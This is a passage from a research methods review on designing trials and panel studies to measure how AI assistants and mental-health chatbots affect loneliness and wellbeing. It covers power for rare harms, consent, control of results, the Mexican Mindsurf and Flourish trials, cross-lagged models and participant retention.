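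Most people would never see a reminder, which makes its effect hard to detect among all users. Suppose that 2% of users have a session long enough to trigger one, and that reminders make those people 0.05 SD less lonely. The average effect across all users is only 0.001 SD, and an experiment would need about 15.7 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The company can instead record when each person in either group first qualifies for a reminder, show reminders only to the treatment group, and compare only the people who qualified. It then needs about 6,300 of them per group, which would take roughly 630,000 users in total. It has to use the first time each person qualifies because the reminders may change who has long sessions later.

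Usage logs don't measure loneliness, so the company also has to ask people about it. It should invite a random sample to answer a short questionnaire and to let researchers link their answers to their usage. It should assign the groups only afterwards, so that the feature can't affect who agrees. Later questionnaires should go out by email, because a reminder that works reduces time in the app, and a pop-up there would miss some of the people the reminder helped most.

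The published randomised trials from AI companies took place outside ordinary use. OpenAI and MIT set up special accounts for paid volunteers, and Google DeepMind assigned topics to participants in its trial of memory. A holdout would be much closer to real life, but everybody in it would still have an assistant, so measuring the effect of the whole product requires a deactivation or encouragement design.

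### How many people it takes to detect a rare harm

An assistant could seriously harm a few people without changing average loneliness, and trials of the usual size would probably not detect the harm. Suppose that 2,000 people use an assistant and none of them has a psychotic episode. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.0015, so a rate of 0.15% is still plausible. Dividing three by the number of participants gives approximately this rate. Among the 400 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025, 0.15% would be 600,000.

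OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of the company's weekly users show signs of a crisis or of unusual attachment. The last two columns give the approximate number of people per group an experiment would need for an 80% chance of detecting an increase.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | To detect a doubling | To detect a rise of a fifth |
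|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 34,000 | 620,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 16,000 | 290,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 16,000 | 290,000 |

At a rate of 0.07%, a trial of 2,000 people would have a one in four chance of containing no cases. Even the six-week Facebook group, with about 5,400 people, would have contained only about four.

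A large company could easily reach the necessary scale. A holdout of 1% of 400 million users would contain 4 million people and could detect a change of about 5% in the rate of possible psychosis or mania. It might also reveal problems sooner than complaints do. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), the journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the first signs of trouble in 2025 was a series of puzzling emails to OpenAI's leaders from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe. If OpenAI had randomised the release, it could have checked whether such conversations were more common among people given the newer version.

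OpenAI's percentages don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic. Only a comparison between randomly assigned groups can show whether a product adds to their number. The classifiers also make mistakes. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. These errors affect both groups, so they don't create a difference between them, but they make a real one harder to detect.

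A more serious problem arises when a feature changes what people tell the assistant. Memory might encourage users to mention suicidal thoughts, and the company would then count more cases even if nobody felt worse. A colder model might lower the count by discouraging users from mentioning such thoughts. Researchers would need some outcomes from outside the conversations, such as medical records that participants agree to share.

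Researchers can't use conversation logs to measure how the assistant as a whole affects rare harms, because people who have stopped using it leave no conversations to classify. They also couldn't persuade hundreds of thousands of people to stop using it for a year, so most of the evidence will have to come from case reports and health records.

### Consent

The best-known experiment on users' emotions is also the main warning about consent. For one week in 2012, Facebook showed some of 689,003 users fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones, then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 and treated acceptance of the site's data policy as consent. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them.

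The Facebook researchers changed people's feeds to see whether their moods would change, which is different from measuring the effects of a feature the company was going to release anyway. It seems odd to object when a company gives such a feature to half its users and checks whether it does harm, but not when it gives the feature to everyone without asking for consent, as companies constantly do.

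Phang and colleagues write that users should know about experiments on emotional wellbeing and opt in to them, particularly when researchers are looking for harm. This is clearly right for surveys and deactivation, and participants in the 2020 experiments consented. But a strict opt-in rule would make most studies of rare harms impossible. If people joined at the same rate as in the 2020 Facebook experiment, a trial with 620,000 people in each group would require more than 600 million invitations. More people would agree to a holdout, since it is less demanding than leaving Facebook, but those in crisis might be the least likely to respond.

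A reasonable compromise would require individual consent for questionnaires and for any change a company makes only to study its effect. When a company staggers the release of a feature it plans to launch anyway, it could count warning signs in aggregate if it has given public notice, offers an easy way to opt out, and has approval from an outside ethics board. It should not withhold a protection it already believes works. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 update reduced undesirable replies in conversations about suicide and other crises by 65% to 80%. Keeping 1% of users on the old model to measure the benefit would have left some suicidal people with worse help.

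### Who controls the results

Meta was involved in two deactivation studies in 2020: the one by Allcott and colleagues, and an internal study with the survey firm Nielsen called Project Mercury. In Project Mercury, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then shut the research down, according to court filings described in Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). The filings come from school districts that are suing the company. Meta disputes the allegation and says it stopped the research because the methods were flawed, as The American Bazaar reports.

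Meta reportedly blamed the result internally on an "existing media narrative", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*. That is a fair scientific concern, but it is a reason to publish the study with its weaknesses explained or to run a better one. A company that can judge a study's methods after seeing the results will be tempted to find fault with them when the results are unwelcome.

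The agreement behind the published experiments removed that choice. The academics took no payment from Meta and had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. They registered the final plan the day before the last survey began. These are strong safeguards, but Meta still drew the sample, switched off the accounts and supplied the usage data, and eight of the 27 authors worked there (Reason, 2025). Publication was also slow. The last survey closed in November 2020, but the working paper did not appear until April 2025 and the journal article until 2026, by which time an assistant would have gone through many versions.

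The nearest equivalent at an AI company is a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people misuse Claude. The groups were free to publish unwelcome findings. The right to review accuracy needs the most scrutiny, because a company could use it to object to interpretations it disagrees with.

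The pilot provided much less than a wellbeing experiment would need. It had no randomisation, and the outside researchers saw only categories and percentages produced by Claude, so they couldn't check its judgements against the conversations or link them to how users felt later. Anthropic also chose groups it already knew and trusted, which is understandable in a pilot but would be a poor way to choose researchers to scrutinise the company.

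The 2020 agreement is the better model for a randomised study of an assistant, with two additions. An outside body should hold a copy of the assignments and the data from the first day, so that the company can't end the study by cutting off access. The contract should also set a date for publishing the main results, whatever they are.

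## The Mexican trial: six months of access to a mental health app

In most of the trials described so far, researchers told people to use a chatbot on a schedule or to stop using one. For *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) instead gave about a thousand distressed Mexican women free access to an app and let them use it as they liked. Use fell steeply within two months, but after six months these women were still doing better than the comparison group.

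The app, Mindsurf, combines a chatbot with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. It draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of what lifts their mood. The company restricts the chatbot to mental health, so the app is not a general-purpose assistant. When asked for a recipe, the chatbot declined and briefly described the principles of healthy eating.

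The researchers recruited women aged 18 to 50 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements about emotional wellbeing. All had at least mild symptoms on a four-question screen for depression and anxiety, and none had a high income or a graduate degree. Of the 1,964 who joined, 983 got the app immediately and 981 after six months.

The team originally registered a trial of 4,000 women with surveys after three and six weeks, according to the change log of *Digital Mental Health Care* (2025). It ended up with half as many women and followed them for six months. Halving the sample makes confidence intervals about 40% wider, but a trial that ended at six weeks could not have shown whether the benefit would last, however many women it surveyed.

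### Better mood, sleep and attendance at work

Angelucci and colleagues combined depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing into one mental health score. Women offered the app scored better than the comparison group by 0.31 SD after one month, 0.32 SD after two and 0.25 SD after six. The average difference over the three surveys was 0.29 SD, about twice what a panel of 25 experts had predicted for the early weeks.

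| Outcome, averaged over the three surveys | Comparison group | Difference with the app |
|---|---|---|
| Depression score (PHQ-8, from 0 to 24) | 11.8 | 1.6 points lower |
| Women with at least moderate depression | 62% | 12 percentage points lower |
| Sleep per night | 7.05 hours | 10 minutes longer |
| Days of work missed per week | 0.49 | 0.08 fewer |
| Saw a therapist in the past month | 15% | 5 percentage points higher |
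| Loneliness | – | 0.20 SD lower |

The comparison group's average on the WHO-5 wellbeing scale also rose, from about 31 at the start to 38 after six months, while the group with the app reached about 43. More than half of the improvement among women with the app would therefore have happened without it, probably because many people answer such an advertisement when they feel especially bad.

Dropout is much less of a concern in this trial than in the Stanford trial. The surveys reached 95%, 94% and 82% of women at one, two and six months, and the groups' response rates never differed by more than two percentage points. The team also messaged the women on WhatsApp every week, asking them to reply with a happy, neutral or sad emoji. The response rate was nine percentage points lower among women with the app, so the researchers calculated Lee bounds for that outcome.

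Every woman knew whether she had the app, which could have affected her answers. To check, the researchers told a random fifth of respondents at the end that they expected the app to improve wellbeing, then asked some questions again. This did not make women with the app report less distress relative to the comparison group. But the 95% interval for this effect runs from an improvement of 0.50 points to a worsening of 0.84. The app's effect on the same scale was an improvement of 0.55 points, so the check could have missed a bias nearly that large.

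### Offering access instead of requiring sessions

In an access-offer trial, researchers randomly give some people a product and let them use it as much or as little as they like. The estimand is the effect of access, which a health service or an employer needs to know before paying for the product.

In the first week, 82% of the women offered Mindsurf used it. The share fell to 56% in week 4, 36% in week 8 and 10% in week 26. Women with access for the full six months averaged 242 minutes of use in total, less than ten minutes a week. In the UK AI Security Institute trial, by contrast, more than three quarters of participants attended all 20 scheduled conversations.

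An access-offer trial is still valid if use falls, because that is part of what happens when people get the product. Suppose an app would improve mental health by 0.5 SD in anyone who used it daily for six months, but only one woman in ten would do so by choice. A trial that required daily sessions would find an effect of 0.5 SD, and a health service that bought the app on that basis would see less benefit than it expected. Excluding the women who stopped using the app would also overestimate the benefit.

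Required sessions can also make a product look worse than it is, because a woman who would have opened Mindsurf only on bad nights might resent having to open it every evening. In the Mexican trial, most women used the app at irregular times, and more than a third of sessions began between 9 pm and 6 am.

The drawback is that you can't tell from an offer why people stop using the chatbot. Some women will have recovered, some will have got bored and some will have found it useless, and the average effect includes all of them.

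The complier effect was 0.33 SD, only slightly larger than the effect of the offer, because 87% of the women downloaded the app. The researchers had planned to count a woman as a user only if she spent at least 20 minutes a week on the app, but they dropped this definition because lighter users seemed to benefit too. A cut-off would cause the same problem in the French trial.

### Would longer use have helped more?

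After three months, Angelucci and colleagues extended full access for a randomly chosen half of the women with the app. The others kept only the mood diary. By the end, the extension had added 68 minutes of use, but mental health was 0.03 SD worse with the extension than without it (95% interval from 0.16 worse to 0.10 better).

At six months, the women who had lost full access at three months were still 0.26 SD better off than the comparison group. Because both groups were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that the benefit can outlast full access to the app. A plausible reason is that women kept up what they had learned. At six months, those offered the app reported more days of breathing exercises, regular bedtimes and setting boundaries with other people.

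The extension is weaker evidence about whether continued use is worthwhile for someone who wants to continue. It added only about five minutes of use a week on average, since most women had already stopped using the app, and the interval does not rule out a benefit of 0.10 SD. It also provides no evidence about the effect of the first month, when women used the app most.

The researchers also examined heavier use by predicting how much each woman would benefit and comparing that prediction with her minutes on the app. In the first month, women at the 75th percentile of use (151 minutes) had a predicted benefit only 0.01 SD larger than women at the 25th (20 minutes). But the predictions used women's characteristics at the start, so two women with the same starting profile would have nearly the same predicted benefit even if one used the app daily and the other never opened it. The result therefore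 shows that the kinds of women who used the app more were not predicted to gain much more, but it doesn't rule out that using the app more makes a difference.

### When mood and use affect each other

It is hard to work out what each week of use did, even with the Mexican team's weekly mood reports and detailed usage logs, because mood is both a cause and a result of use. A woman who feels low on Sunday may open the app on Monday, and what she does there may affect how she feels the next Sunday, and so whether she opens it again.

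An invented two-week trial with 800 women shows the problem. A randomly chosen half use an app in week 1. By the end of that week, 25% of the users are in a low mood, compared with 50% of the others. All the women then choose whether to use the app in week 2, and 75% of those in a low mood do, compared with 25% of those who feel fine. Without the app in week 2, final distress is 12 points for women who were in a low mood after week 1 and 6 points for those who felt fine. Using the app that week lowers either score by 2 points.

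The true effect of using the app in both weeks instead of neither is a 3.5-point drop in distress. Using it in week 2 directly lowers distress by 2 points. Using it in week 1 accounts for the other 1.5, because it prevents a low mood in a quarter of the women that would have raised their distress by 6 points.

| Use of the app | Mood after week 1 | Women | Final distress | Chance of their week 2 choice | Women after weighting |
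|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weeks | Low | 75 | 10 | 75% | 100 |
| Both weeks | Fine | 75 | 4 | 25% | 300 |
| Neither week | Low | 50 | 12 | 25% | 200 |
| Neither week | Fine | 150 | 6 | 75% | 200 |

Distress averaged 7.0 among women who used the app in both weeks and 7.5 among those who never used it. This simple comparison makes the app seem to lower distress by only half a point, because low mood led women to use it in week 2.

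The usual remedy is to adjust for mood after week 1, by comparing women in low mood with each other and women who felt fine with each other. Both comparisons give a difference of 2 points. This is closer to the true effect than the unadjusted estimate, but it is still biased, because the adjustment removes the part of the app's effect that came from improving mood in week 1.

Inverse-probability weighting solves this by changing how much each woman counts. Researchers estimate how likely each woman was to make the choice she made, given her mood and earlier use, and weight her by one divided by that chance. A woman who felt fine and used the app anyway had a 25% chance of doing so, so she counts as four women. She stands in for the three similar women who didn't use it. (Chance decided use in week 1, so those weights are the same for everybody and cancel out.)

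After weighting, the women who used the app in both weeks include 100 who were low and 300 who were fine, exactly the proportions that week 1 use produces. Their average distress is 5.5. The average for women who never used the app is 9.0, and the difference is the correct 3.5 points. A marginal structural model is a regression fitted to the weighted data, which here would be:

final distress = 9 − 1.5 × (used in week 1) − 2 × (used in week 2)

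The method works only if researchers have measured everything that affects both use and later mood. If nobody had recorded mood in the example, all women with the same earlier use would have had the same estimated chance of using the app in week 2, and weighting would have produced the misleading estimate of half a point. In a real trial, a quarrel on Wednesday might lead a woman to use the app that night and leave her miserable on Sunday. A weekly emoji wouldn't capture the quarrel, so researchers would wrongly attribute her misery to the app.

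Weighting also requires that some women in every mood use the app and some don't. If every woman in a low mood opened it, researchers couldn't use weights to estimate how such women fare without it. Long trials make the problem worse because the chances multiply from week to week. A woman whose choice had an 80% chance in each of 26 weeks would get a weight of about 330, so a few women could determine the result. Researchers can make the weights less extreme by scaling them, for example by the chance of each choice given earlier use alone, and by grouping weeks into months.

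Even with good data, this is an observational analysis inside a randomised trial. The random extension of access gives more trustworthy evidence, but on a narrower question. Weighting is most useful where researchers can't randomise, such as when estimating the effect of steady use over six months.

### The Flourish trial

An American trial also found that an app built for wellbeing made people less lonely. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three institutions to use an app called Flourish for six weeks or to join a waiting list. Its chatbot, Sunnie, ran on versions of GPT-4o and suggested activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. The researchers went slightly beyond offering access by asking students to try to use the app at least two days a week.

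On the three-item loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, the average fell from 5.58 to 5.10 among students with the app and from 5.60 to 5.40 among those on the waiting list, a difference of about 0.17 SD. Students with the app also reported more positive feelings by week 6 (0.33 SD) and scored higher on belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. The trial found no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

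Six of the eight main outcomes showed significant results, all with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight outcomes. The six effects are all in the same direction, but the outcomes overlap, and participants' general wish to be positive about a free app could raise all of them together.

Three of the six authors have ties to the product. Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and Julian De Freitas, who led the companion experiments described earlier, advises it and owns shares. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection, declare no conflicts. The team registered its hypotheses and published its data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis, but these steps don't remove any influence the ties had on the trial's design.

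The researchers measured use less reliably than in the Mexican trial. To protect students' privacy, they relied on students to copy totals from the app's activity log. Cachia and colleagues report that students used the app on an average of 3.49 days a week, but their fortnightly figures work out to only 2.3 to 2.9 days a week.

### How waiting lists can inflate a benefit

Both trials promised the comparison group the app later. This is fairer than giving people nothing and may keep them in the study, but people who expect help in a few months may put off looking for it elsewhere.

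A meta-analysis of 333 trials of therapy for depression, *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, found an average benefit of 0.95 SD against waiting lists and 0.63 SD against usual care. People who received therapy improved about equally in both sets of trials, so the difference came mainly from the comparison groups, which improved by 0.37 SD on waiting lists and 0.64 SD in usual care. If waiting inflated the Mexican result in the same proportion, the true benefit would be about 0.19 SD instead of 0.29. This estimate is rough because the meta-analysis excluded programmes without human support.

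Waiting for treatment may even be worse than having no prospect of it. In *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014), the odds of improving were 2.9 times as high for people who got no treatment as for people on waiting lists, though the difference did not persist after the researchers adjusted for publication bias. In the trial reported in *A dialectical behavior therapy skills training smartphone app for recurrent binge eating*, the waiting group's average number of binges rose from 14 to 18.

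By contrast, *Social-Media-Based Mental Health Interventions*, another meta-analysis, found smaller benefits in comparisons with waiting lists than in other comparisons. It suggests this is because people who sign up through online advertisements may find other help while they wait. The Mexican women also signed up through online advertisements, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

The comparison group did not get worse, which is reassuring, but waiting for the app could still explain part of the increase in therapy. At every survey, about 15% of the comparison group had seen a therapist in the past month. If the promise of an app led some women to postpone therapy, that figure would have been higher without the promise, and the measured increase would be larger than the app's real effect.

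The same team is now studying delay directly. *Windows of Opportunity* (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2026) registers a trial that will test whether people who ask for help lose their motivation if they have to wait. It divides 600 women into three groups, which get an app almost at once, after about a month or after the study ends. Since all three groups eventually get the app, measuring the effect of promising access would require a fourth group with no such promise.

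### What carries over to a general assistant

The Mexican trial's methods would suit trials of AI assistants. Researchers can give people a subscription to an assistant, record use automatically and keep surveying those who stop using it. They can also randomise how long access lasts. Like the Stanford trial, the Mexican one suggests that minutes of use are a poor measure of a product's effect.

The size of the benefit does not carry over to general-purpose AI assistants. Mindsurf teaches techniques for feeling better, and the women who got it were distressed and had responded to an advertisement about their wellbeing. The effect was 0.42 SD among those with moderate distress at the start and 0.21 SD among those with mild distress, so it could be smaller still among people who are not distressed and use an assistant for tasks such as spreadsheets.

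The pattern of use may also differ. A therapy app can succeed when its users stop needing it, whereas people often build an assistant into their routines. The benefits of Mindsurf persisted after women stopped using it, but that is no reason to expect harms or benefits from continued use of ChatGPT to persist as well.

Keeping the comparison group away from the product would also be difficult in a trial of an AI assistant. Women who weren't given access to Mindsurf used it for less than a minute on average, but anyone on a waiting list for an assistant can open a free one the same day. A trial that gave out free subscriptions would then compare paid with free versions more than it compared having an assistant with not having one.

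The French trial found that daily personal conversations, mostly with general-purpose tools, made people lonelier, but both wellbeing apps appeared to reduce loneliness. The difference could be due to the apps' exercises and their encouragement to contact other people, the use of waiting lists, the greater distress of the Mexican women, or the freedom to use the app only when it seemed useful.

Comparing a therapy chatbot directly with an assistant would help separate these explanations. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. With about 60 people per group, a simple comparison of final scores could reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 SD or more, so a pilot this size could easily miss a benefit like the one in Mexico.

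## The 12-month panel: following users over the long term

Evidence on a year of chatbot use comes from panel studies, in which researchers survey the same people several times without intervening. The most informative study so far is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. They found that lonelier people turned to chatbots more. They also found some evidence that people who turned to chatbots more felt lonelier later.

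### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults at four-month intervals. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Each time, participants said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, such as asking for advice on life decisions, chatting regularly or seeking company. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. The questions were about chatbots in general, so the answers presumably cover both assistants and companion apps.

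The researchers measured loneliness in two ways, with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, as did people who felt less connected. More chatbot use also predicted more emotional isolation four months later, but did not significantly predict less social connection.

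Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use had a "small effect" on later isolation and that isolation had a similar-sized effect on later use. The link from loneliness to use is the firmer finding because it appeared on both measures, while the evidence of harm depends on one question. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that people's sense of social connection is part of a stable self-image, which a modest change in chatbot use is unlikely to reshape. That is plausible, but one significant result out of two could also be chance, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

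### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers usually analyse surveys like these with a cross-lagged model. It predicts each person's loneliness and chatbot use from their levels of both at the previous survey. If earlier use predicts later loneliness among people who started equally lonely, that counts as an effect of use under this model.

The simplest form of the model can produce an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose half of a panel is shy and half is outgoing. Shy people usually score 6 for loneliness and chat with an AI six days a month, while outgoing people usually score 4 and chat two days a month. Chatting has no effect on anyone. At each survey, a person's loneliness score is equally likely to be one point above or below its usual level.

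| People who score 5 at the first survey | Days of chatting a month | Average loneliness at the next survey |
|---|---|---|
| Shy people having a good month | 6 | 6 |
| Outgoing people having a bad month | 2 | 4 |

Both groups start at 5, but the heavier users finish two points lonelier because everyone has drifted back to their own usual level. In the simple model, each extra day of chatting would appear to add half a point of loneliness. This is a common problem. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested the model on randomly chosen pairs of correlated variables from a large longitudinal study, and the results almost always suggested a causal effect.

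The random-intercept version of the model deals with this by estimating each person's usual level and analysing only the departures from it:

loneliness at a survey = the person's usual loneliness + this survey's departure

this survey's departure = *a* × last survey's departure in loneliness + *b* × last survey's departure in chatbot use + everything else

A matching pair of equations predicts chatbot use. The coefficient *b* shows whether people become lonelier than they usually are after using chatbots more than they usually do. In the invented panel, nobody's use ever changes, so there are no departures from usual use to produce the spurious effect. Separating usual levels from departures takes at least three surveys, as *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* notes, and Folk and Dunn had four.

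Defenders of the simpler model object to this version because many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences between people, as Hamaker (2023) reports in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*. The objection is reasonable for AI. This version can detect the effects of recent changes in use, but the worry about assistants is largely about long-term use. If three years of ChatGPT had already made someone lonelier before the first survey, this version would treat that loneliness as part of their usual level and set it aside.

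### A third cause that changes over time

Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays the same and has a constant effect, such as a shy temperament or a childhood in care, but not of things that change. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, give the example of a party, which makes someone talkative that evening and happier over the following days. Talkative days would then predict happier days afterwards even if talking had no effect on happiness, and adjusting for happiness on the day of the party would not fully solve the problem.

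Chatbot use could mislead in the same way. Suppose a woman loses her job in April and spends much of that month talking to ChatGPT about applications and money, so her use is high at the May survey. Her loneliness has barely risen by then, because her old colleagues are still in touch. By September they have stopped writing, and she is much lonelier. In the model, her heavy use comes before a rise in loneliness, although losing the job caused both.

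Folk and Dunn asked about some events of this kind, including moving house, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. None of them predicted more chatbot use at the next survey, so they are unlikely to explain the results. But illness, debt, a slowly worsening depression or a quarrel with a sister might still explain them. For this reason, Folk warned against calling the pattern a spiral.

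The gap between surveys also matters. Marttila, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*, surveyed 753 Finnish adults every six months from 2021 to 2023. When people's internet use was more compulsive than usual for them, they were also lonelier than usual, but neither change predicted the other six or twelve months later. If one affects the other, it probably does so within weeks, and surveys six months apart, or even four, can't show which came first. Randomly offering half of a panel a subscription to an assistant, or a paid break from one, would settle the order of events, and the panel's regular surveys could measure the effects.

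### The users who disappear

A year-long study also has to keep its participants. Of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants, 979 (46%) completed all four surveys and 466 completed three. Retention was lower in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and received responses from 439 of them (37%) about a year later.

The main reason was that Zhang and colleagues had recruited everyone through Prolific, an online panel, and 59.5% of the original participants had left it by the time of the second survey. In line with Prolific's policies, the researchers had collected no identifying details, so they had no other way to reach these people. About 478 people remained, and 92% of them answered. Most of those missing from the second survey might have been willing to take part.

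The people who returned also differed from those who didn't. Based on the published coefficients, a user whose initial engagement with the app was one SD above average had roughly a 27% chance of returning, compared with 48% for a user one SD below average. People with higher wellbeing were less likely to return too. The second survey therefore under-represented people who were doing well and heavy users, who matter most to the question. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured.

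Their main finding is that people who engaged more with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. They see this as consistent with chatbots displacing human company. However, they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so we can't tell whether it had fallen, or whether it fell before or after chatbot use rose. Someone who saw less of others because their friends had moved away would have given the same answers.

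### Keeping people in a trial

Small losses at each survey compound. A trial that keeps 95% of its participants at each of four follow-up surveys ends with 81% of them (0.95⁴ = 0.81), and one that keeps 90% each time ends with 66%. The loss of precision is modest: confidence intervals would be about 11% wider in the first case and 23% wider in the second than if everyone had stayed. Bias is the greater danger, because the more participants are missing, the more the groups can come to differ.

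In real panels, most dropout happens early. In the Finnish study, 78% of the original respondents answered the second survey. Each later survey had 91% to 95% as many respondents as the one before, and 58% of the original respondents answered the sixth. A trial can allow for this by sending two surveys a few weeks apart and randomising only the people who answer both. Most of the early losses then happen before randomisation, so they can't unbalance the groups. The drawback is that the participants are more conscientious, and they may also use an assistant more deliberately.

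Only 49% of the original Finnish respondents completed all six surveys, and some people who missed one came back later. A trial should therefore keep inviting people who miss a survey, unless they have asked to leave.

Researchers have to arrange most of the long-term follow-up at the start, because they can't ask permission from people they can no longer find. The first consent form should cover later contact, including after the intervention ends, and any use of outside records. Participants can give an email address, a phone number and the name of a relative who would know if they moved. Researchers who recruit through a panel like Prolific need to check before the trial begins whether the panel allows this.

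The evidence on what else improves retention is thin. *Strategies to improve retention in randomised trials*, a 2021 Cochrane review by Gillies and colleagues, covered 81 retention experiments and found high-certainty evidence for none of its 52 comparisons. It found moderate-certainty evidence that combining a payment with a reminder or advance notice helps, as does giving people a pen when they join, and that adding a diary to the usual follow-up makes retention worse. Trials of chatbots often ask for daily entries, which may be worth the loss in retention over two weeks but probably not over a year. Short bursts of daily questions a few times a year would be a reasonable compromise.

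Most of those experiments involved postal questionnaires, but Khadjesari and colleagues (2011) tested payments in an online trial of a website for people who wanted to drink less. Offering £5 in vouchers, charity donations or a prize draw made no clear difference to the response rate after three months. In a separate test at 12 months, offering a £10 voucher raised the response rate from 28% to 37%. So payment helps if it is large enough, but most participants in this trial still didn't respond. The payment also has to be the same in every group, for the reasons the Stanford trial made clear.

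Short surveys are a sensible precaution whatever the evidence on payments. A three-item loneliness scale and a few questions about recent contact with other people take a minute or two, and researchers can save the longer questionnaires for the first and last surveys. With participants' consent, researchers could also use linked records, counting phone calls from phone bills or antidepressant prescriptions from medical records. Neither count measures loneliness, but both would take no further effort from participants and would cover people who have stopped answering questions.

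### When early and late results differ

A trial of Tennessee's public pre-kindergarten programme shows how much a long follow-up can change a conclusion. The programme had more applicants than places, so a lottery decided which of 2,990 children from low-income families were offered a place. Lipsey, Farran and Durkin reported in 2018 that the children who attended did better on achievement tests at the end of the year. The other children caught up during kindergarten, and by third grade they were ahead. A follow-up published in 2022 found that the children offered a place still had lower test scores in sixth grade, when the gap was widest, and had worse disciplinary records.

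If the evaluation had stopped after a year, the programme would have looked like a success. The early tests covered only 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to them, but the later results came from state education records for the full sample, so the researchers could follow families who would not have answered a questionnaire six years later.

An assistant's effects could also change direction over time, because some likely effects are quick and others are slow. In the trials described earlier, the relief users felt after a conversation faded within a month, as did most of the extra appeal of a warm manner.

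Friendships change more slowly, and some measures register the change later still. Suppose a man phones his brother every week, and using an assistant leads him to make 10% fewer calls each month than the month before. The Lubben scale, which is based on monthly contact, would register no change until about the fourteenth month. A count of calls in the past four weeks would show a fall of more than a quarter after three months. A year-long trial therefore needs measures of how often people are in touch as well as how many people they know.

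Even a real decline in contact might have a cause other than AI. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis by Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl of recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that the number of words people spoke each day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. If the trend has continued, a panel of AI users would talk less each year even if AI had no effect on them, and researchers would need a comparison group to separate that decline from any effect of AI.

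Dependence takes time to develop and is hard to see while the assistant is available. A trial could test for it by ending a year of access with a short, randomly timed break and recording how people manage without the assistant. The break would also show whether they had lost the habit of asking other people for help. Zhao and colleagues' participants seem to have recovered that habit within two weeks, but after five years of asking only an assistant, a person may no longer know whom to ask.

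Slow effects can also be good. In another experiment that Dunn worked on, people who prepared for a difficult conversation with an AI's help were more likely to have it than people who had used the AI for an unrelated task. If such a conversation repairs a friendship, the benefit could be greater after a year than on the day itself.

Measuring people after the intervention ends separates the effect of using an assistant from any effect that lasts after they stop. If a difference in loneliness disappears once a free subscription runs out, it depended on continued use. If it remains, something else in people's lives has probably changed. This requires a comparison group that still hasn't been given the assistant. In the Mexican trial, the comparison group received the app after six months, as promised, so the trial can't show what happened to the benefit after that. For a longer follow-up,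 researchers could pay the comparison group instead of promising it the product.

### When the assistant changes during the study

A company may replace its model several times in a year. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's record of updates, so they could not tell whether the app had changed or how that might have affected its users.

A trial can avoid the problem by giving everybody a fixed version. The most secure choice is a model with published weights, which the UK trial used. A fixed version suits an explanatory question, such as whether a particular manner causes dependence. It works less well over a year, because participants will notice that the free assistant on their phone is better and use that instead, and the results will describe a model that few people still want.

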